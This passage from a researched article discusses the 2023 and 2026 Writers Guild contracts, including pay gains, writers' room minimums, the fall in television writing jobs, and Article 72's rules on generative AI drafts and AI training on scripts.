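| Pay for popular streaming programs | Residual based on viewing | None | Bonus above a set audience |
| Guild's estimate of yearly value | $429 million | $86 million | $233 million |

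The Guild proposed raises that compound to about 16.9%, the companies offered about 9.3%, and the two sides agreed on about 13%, almost exactly halfway between. Howard Rodman, Keyser's successor as president, told Eidlin that half the Guild's members work for the minimum. Keyser hoped the new rates would help better-paid writers too. He said that some companies refused to pay even senior writers more than $12,500 a week, and that the minimum for writer-producers in many rooms would now be $14,000.

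The Guild conceded most on the size of writers' rooms. For a ten-episode season, it had asked for eight writers, including five at producer level, and it got five, including three at producer level. Taylor Sheridan, one of television's most successful writers, had publicly opposed any minimum number of writers. Keyser replied in August, "I don't negotiate with Taylor Sheridan." The final agreement exempted seasons written entirely by one person, so a showrunner can still work alone.

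The contract also addressed the loss of training that had worried Keyser in 2017. On many streaming and pay-television dramas filmed in the United States or Canada, the company must keep two writer-producers besides the showrunner for 20 weeks of production, or for the whole production if it is shorter. The showrunner may instead divide those jobs among several writers and bring each back for the episode they wrote, much as Keyser and Ray had done on *The Last Tycoon*.

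A program qualifies for the streaming bonus if at least 20% of the service's domestic subscribers watch it in its first 90 days, or in the first 90 days of a later year. The writer's bonus is 50% of the fixed residual, or $16,415 for a one-hour episode. Keyser told TheWrap that a repeat on a traditional network brings in more advertising money, whereas it is hard to say what another viewing is worth to a streaming service. So the Guild had invited the companies to suggest their own formula. Keyser called the result "a foot in the door" on viewing figures. The companies also agreed to give the Guild the total hours viewed for each of their own high-budget streaming programs, but the Guild may publish only combined figures.

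The companies had agreed to some of the contract's gains before the strike, including a higher earnings limit on span and new script fees for staff writers, which Alex O'Keefe, a writer on *The Bear*, praised in his interview with Eidlin. They never agreed to the Guild's proposal on minimum weekly pay for writers during post-production. In May they had offered only annual meetings on artificial intelligence, but by September they had accepted contractual limits on it.

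### Was it enough?

The Guild estimated that the agreement was worth $147 million a year more than the May offer, or $441 million over three years, which closed about 43% of the gap between that offer and the Guild's proposal. Writers' earnings fell by $603 million in 2023, to $1.29 billion, according to TheWrap's *Writers’ Earnings Plunged 32% After WGA Strike, Decline of ‘Peak TV’* (2024). The strike caused only part of that loss, and later contracts build on the terms it won, so the two figures don't show whether it paid for itself. The gains are also worth less when companies hire fewer writers. O'Keefe had $63 in the bank when the strike ended, though he considered the sacrifice necessary.

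The companies argued that they could not take on new costs while streaming was losing money and investors wanted profits. Keyser accepted that they had serious problems but said the writers' terms would only move money around within a show's budget. He recalled chief executives telling him that the deal had "nothing to do with our bottom line". If he reported them accurately, cost does not explain why the companies held out for five months.

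The World Socialist Web Site also criticized Keyser from the left, saying after the Labor Day video that he and other leaders were preparing to "betray and shut down the strike". It objected most to his calling the companies partners while their executives were trying to starve the writers out. It also pointed out that as governor of Arizona, Babbitt, whose speeches Keyser had once written, had sent the National Guard against striking copper miners.

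Keyser liked to repeat a saying of Young's that answers the first point: "first you have to make war, and then you have to make peace." A better answer is that three weeks after the video, the committee had won terms on room size, second drafts and streaming success, though the companies had rejected its proposals on all three in May. But the critics were right that the writers would settle while the actors were still on strike, and the writers might have won more by staying out with them.

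### The fall in writing jobs

Keyser expected people to blame the strike for a shortage of work. In October 2023 he said the boom in streaming series was ending anyway, and that people had been talking about it well before the walkout. He had warned members about such talk in his first speech. He acknowledged that some writers might truthfully say they had lost work because of the strike.

The number of television series covered by the Guild fell from 362 in the 2022–23 season to 228 in 2023–24, and writing jobs on them fell 42%, from 3,138 to 1,819, according to the WGA's April 2025 employment snapshot. Even in 2019–20 there had been 2,722 jobs. The Guild blamed the decline of cable, investors' demands for quicker profits from streaming, and the companies' refusal to settle sooner. In blaming that refusal, it conceded that the length of the strike had some effect.

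Movieguide's *What the Staggering Drop in TV Writing Positions Tells Us About Hollywood* argued that the Guild was partly at fault, because studios could afford higher wages only by cutting jobs. The Guild's figures give this limited support. The average series employed 8.7 writers in 2022–23 and 8.0 a year later, so smaller staffs explain only a little of the fall in jobs. Most of the jobs were lost because there were 134 fewer series. Higher pay could have discouraged companies from ordering series, but the new staffing rules covered only seasons whose first script was written after December 1, 2023, which was too late for much of what aired in 2023–24.

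If the shutdown were the only cause, work would probably have recovered more sharply. In 2025, 27% fewer WGA West members reported any earnings than at the peak three years earlier, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*, which summarizes an August 2026 report in Deadline. Jobs across the Los Angeles entertainment industry fell by 25% between 2022 and 2025, according to an Otis College study cited by WSWS (2026). This wider decline fits Keyser's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the strikes also put other entertainment workers out of work and may have given companies a reason to cut back for good. The economic researcher Patrick Adler, interviewed by Elaine Low for The Ankler, suggested that downturns also lead to strikes, which come when "the pie is shrinking".

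Writers disagreed about whether the strike had been worth it. Several television writers surveyed by The Ankler doubted it after they returned to a smaller industry, while Damon Lindelof, who had joined the pickets, expected the gains to come over the long term. Streaming residuals give some support to both views. Writers' total streaming residuals fell from $346.6 million in 2024 to $330.7 million in 2025, the first decline on record, according to Фильм Про's *Конец потокового Клондайка* (2026), a Russian report on figures published by *Variety*. But residuals for programs made for streaming services, which the 2023 contract had improved, rose.

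## What did the 2023 contract settle about AI, and how has Keyser explained it?

When the writers walked out in May 2023, artificial intelligence was the last open issue on the Guild's published two-page list. ChatGPT, a program that writes text on request, had been public for about five months. The Guild stated its proposal in one sentence. Under the proposal, AI could not write or rewrite literary material, the contract's term for the scripts, outlines and other written work that earn a writer pay and credit. Companies also could not use AI output as source material, such as a novel being adapted into a script, or train AI on members' work. The companies rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

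### How a footnote became a central demand

August did much of the Guild's work on AI. He recalled on Scriptnotes that in the committee's first meetings AI was "just a tiny little footnote at the end". Colleagues asked whether they were really going to talk about it, and he explained why he thought they should, though it did not yet seem very important even to him. He reported in *AI and Copyright* (2023) that he spoke about AI for WGA West at a U.S. Copyright Office session two weeks into the strike. The studios' trade association also spoke there.

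The companies' refusal to bargain changed members' minds. August said members took it as a sign that the companies were "looking to do things with AI". Keyser similarly said AI "turned out to be a gift in some ways", because the companies "made us afraid of it in ways that we hadn't been before". He called the refusal a huge mistake, and August thought the companies had largely admitted that.

The companies' refusal was weak evidence that they had a plan. They may just have been unwilling to write rules for uses that nobody could yet describe, an explanation TheWrap raised with Keyser after the strike. But an annual meeting gave writers no protection if the companies did have a plan, so it was reasonable for writers to assume that they did.

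Keyser also used AI to connect demands that had been hard to explain together. The Guild was already arguing that companies hired too few writers for each series. Keyser said AI fitted that argument because companies seeking efficiency could replace a reasonable number of writers with "very few writers and a machine". A minimum staff would be worth less if the company could give the real writing to software, and limits on software would not help writers who had not been hired.

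Keyser said the issue of AI linked writers to workers across America who feared that a machine could replace them. August, who gave many of the Guild's interviews on AI, found that reporters would stop recording to tell him the same thing was happening in their own industry. Keyser maintained that the Guild "didn't overhype AI", but he was judging his own campaign, which clearly benefited from the fear of being replaced.

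The long strike gave the Guild time to improve its proposals. August admitted that the first ones did not require a company to tell writers when it gave them AI-generated material. The Guild had asked for a ban on AI writing, which may have made disclosure seem unnecessary, although writers would have needed it to notice a breach. Meanwhile the directors' union, which August thought had shown no interest in AI, had to negotiate its own terms on the subject. He thought the language it got was so weak that it angered writers and drew more attention to AI.

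By August 2023 the companies had changed their position and promised that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, according to ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023). Keyser told TheWrap that AI was easier to discuss with individual executives than some other subjects. The legal language was harder and took a lot of time at the end, because nobody knew what the technology would do to the industry.

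### What the companies agreed to

The terms are in Article 72 of the contract, which WGA (2023) published in full. The article covers generative AI, meaning software that learns patterns from data and uses them to produce content. It leaves out older AI tools, such as those used for visual effects, except in a rule that applies to both kinds. Neither is a person, so neither can be a "writer", and nothing either produces is literary material.

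The Guild had asked for a ban, but Article 72 does not stop a studio from generating a screenplay with AI. It does remove most of what the studio would save on the next writer it hires. A studio that tells a writer to work from unpublished AI text must disclose where the text came from. It cannot count the text as assigned material, which would reduce the writer's minimum pay, or as source material, which would affect the credit.

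The studio also cannot use the text to deny the writer separated rights, which the originator of a story can keep after a company buys the script. These rights can bring benefits such as payments for sequels.

Suppose a studio uses AI to generate a complete screenplay, then hires a writer to revise it. The contract includes almost the same example. The middle column below shows what the studio could have tried to argue if the contract had not addressed AI.

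| | Without the AI terms | Under Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| What the studio tells the writer | Possibly nothing | That AI produced the draft |
| Minimum pay | The fee for a rewrite | The fee for a full screenplay, plus an extra payment due when the writer starts without assigned material |
| Credit | The AI draft counts as source material | The AI draft does not count |
| Separated rights | The AI draft may disqualify the writer | The AI draft cannot disqualify the writer |

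If the studio later gives the revised script to a second writer, it may pay that writer the rewrite minimum. The Guild then considers the first writer's script when it decides who gets credit. For both pay and credit, the first human writer counts as the first writer of the screenplay.

A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated story and asks only for the script still owes at least the combined minimum for story and script. For a one-hour network prime-time episode, that minimum was $46,759 in the last year of the 2023 contract, according to the WGA's summary of the 2026 terms.

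Credit also affects pay. Until the 2026 contract, a writer credited only for the script of an episode with no story credit received only the script's share of any fixed residual. The new contract pays the whole residual, which the Guild says is an increase of 44% to 54%, so the missing story credit had been costing the writer about a third of the residual. A writer working from an AI-generated story could have lost the same share if the story had counted as source material.

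The protection guarantees only minimums, so a studio could still offer an established screenwriter less than usual on the grounds that a draft already exists. It also applies only to AI text that nobody has published or otherwise exploited. The companies promised not to publish AI text to evade the rule, but the Guild might struggle to prove that motive.

Writers may use AI if the company consents and they follow its policies. The company can refuse, for instance because AI might weaken its copyright in the script. The company cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write, though it can require the use of a program that checks for plagiarism. When a writer uses AI with permission, the result counts as literary material and the writer keeps full pay and credit.

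Keyser told TheWrap that the Guild had won "deep meaningful protections": AI output is not literary material, the credited writer must be a person, and AI cannot reduce that person's compensation. This is a fair summary on minimum pay. But Article 72 doesn't limit how much of a script a willing writer may produce with AI, or require a company to hire a certain number of writers. If a few writers chose to work much faster with AI, only the separate terms on room size would stop a company from employing fewer writers.

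### Who may train AI on scripts

Keyser said he had not understood the issue of AI training when the negotiations began. He later drew a distinction based on who owns the copyright. Technology firms such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft own no copyright in members' scripts, so if they train AI on them, they create a problem for both the writers and the studios. "There, I think we and the companies are on the same side," he told TheWrap.

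Whether studios could train AI on their own scripts was a harder question. August explained in remarks for WGA West soon after the strike that film and television writers usually work for hire, so the studio holds the copyright. But the MBA gives writers some contractual rights in the same scripts. A studio could argue that it may train software on a script because it bought the script, while a writer could answer that the contract limits how the studio may reuse the work and that the writer never sold the right to use it for training.

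The 2023 contract left these arguments unresolved, and both sides reserved their rights. For example, it allows a writer who has kept certain reserved rights, or the Guild on that writer's behalf, to claim that those rights cover training AI on the material. A writer without them would probably need a different argument. Keyser said the two sides would negotiate "whenever the time comes" that their rights conflict.

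The 2023 contract arguably left a gap on AI training. The Guild had asked the companies not to train AI on members' work, but it ended the strike with only the right to dispute the practice later. Writers receive no money from that claim until somebody enforces it, and by then a studio may have finished the training.

Still, the reservation was probably better than the other terms the Guild could have got. The law was unsettled, and the companies had refused a ban. If the Guild had accepted a small fee or a vague promise, it might have conceded that studios already had the right to train AI on writers' work. Keyser's position preserved the claim, although it depended on writers finding out what a studio was doing.

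### Can the Guild enforce the terms?

Disclosure is a particular weakness because writers depend on the company to be honest, and may have no reliable way to recognize an AI draft if they aren't told. The companies agreed to meet the Guild at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss how they use AI, but they can insist on confidentiality. The Guild also kept its right under labor law to demand information it needs to enforce the contract.

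A 2025 article in Written By, WGA West's magazine, reported that the Guild had met separately with every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were generating scripts with AI or assigning writers to work on AI material. However, the Guild's knowledge comes largely from the companies and from members who may not know whether this is happening.

The finding could mean that studios lost interest in AI drafts because the contract made them pay the next writer as the first writer, or that they never intended to use such drafts much. If they never intended to, the fear that Keyser called a gift was greater than the immediate danger.

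John Rogers, a co-chair of WGA West's AI Advisory Committee, warned in the same article that the studios would "take every opportunity to underpay us" if the Guild relaxed. The committee collects writers' reports of how they encounter AI at work, such as software that transcribes pitch meetings, where writers try to sell a project. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Guild tells members to refuse transcription because a transcript amounts to free written material that the company keeps. Keyser had tried to stop companies from getting free work when he was president, long before software could transcribe meetings.

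### Pressure on the studios

Keyser believed that writers and studios were on the same side against AI companies, but in December 2024 the Guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, to complain that they had not acted. The Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild demands studios stop tech companies from training AI* (2024) reported that the Guild accused them of letting technology companies "plunder entire libraries without permission or compensation". Advanced Television's *WGA tells studios to sue AI trainers* (2024) reported that the Guild wanted "immediate legal action" and asked why an industry that had fought piracy for decades was standing by.

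A studio still loses something when another company copies its scripts without paying, so the letter doesn't show that Keyser was wrong about the studios' interests. But the studios, as the copyright owners, were in the best position to sue, and writers could not make them do so.

A paid license falls between Keyser's two cases. The AI company does the training, but the studio gives permission and collects the money. The studio is then no longer an ally, and the writer's dispute is with the studio over who should be paid. Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI, which later collapsed, made this a practical question before the next contract talks.

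### The 2026 contract

August and the television writer Danielle Sanchez-Witzel chaired the negotiating committee for the 2026 contract. The Guild's published list of committee members did not include Keyser. The Guild needed money for its health plan, and the companies wanted a contract longer than three years. The two sides reached an agreement on April 4, 2026, after only three weeks of talks.

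The Guild kept all of its 2023 AI protections. It had decided that they needed little change even though the technology had advanced greatly, according to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks*. Its main concern was licensing, but talks on that issue stalled quickly. The AMPTP cited the failed Disney deal as evidence that studios had not seriously developed a way to earn money from AI licenses.

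Early reports made the result sound stronger than it was. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* said that studios would have to meet the Guild if they planned to license writers' work, and that the Guild could then negotiate payment. It also said that the companies did not want to set any payment for such licenses in this contract.

Under the memorandum of agreement from WGA (2026), a company must notify the Guild in writing if it grants a license, but it doesn't have to do so while considering one. If the Guild asks, the company must then meet to discuss the license, including "remuneration, if any". The company could sign the license before the meeting and offer writers nothing. According to the Guild's web page, the notice must include any payment for writers, but the memorandum doesn't require that.

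The duty to give notice is also narrow. It applies only when an unaffiliated company pays to license the scripts and uses them to train a commercial AI system that is open to the public and creates new output. A studio that trains a private system on its own scripts does not have to give notice. Keyser had found the writers' position least clear in that case. The Guild can ask about such training at the regular meetings, and both sides have reserved their claims.

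The contract runs until May 1, 2030. August pointed out that the Guild had accepted four-year contracts in the 1960s and 1970s and later returned to three-year ones. Four years is still a long time to leave this question open, because the companies tend to treat old clauses as settled, as Keyser had complained. The express reservation of rights should make it harder for them to argue that training is settled, but the Guild has now gone through two negotiations without agreeing on a price.

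WGA East has also tried to protect scripts from AI outside the contract. In October 2026 it began offering members free software that makes a script unreadable to most AI models but still readable to people (Phillips, 2026, *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company*). The software may protect a draft that a writer sends to an agent or a possible buyer, but it cannot stop a studio from licensing a script it already owns.

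The courts may matter more. The entertainment lawyer Jonathan Handel told TheWrap in 2026 that judges had not settled whether fair use allows AI companies to train on copyrighted work without permission. He expected studios to avoid another large licensing deal until their lawyers were certain of the law. WGA West has supported copyright owners in several cases, including *The New York Times*' suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. Studios will have much less to sell to AI companies if those companies win, but a win for copyright owners would make licenses more valuable and give writers a stronger reason to press the claim that Keyser and the committee left open.
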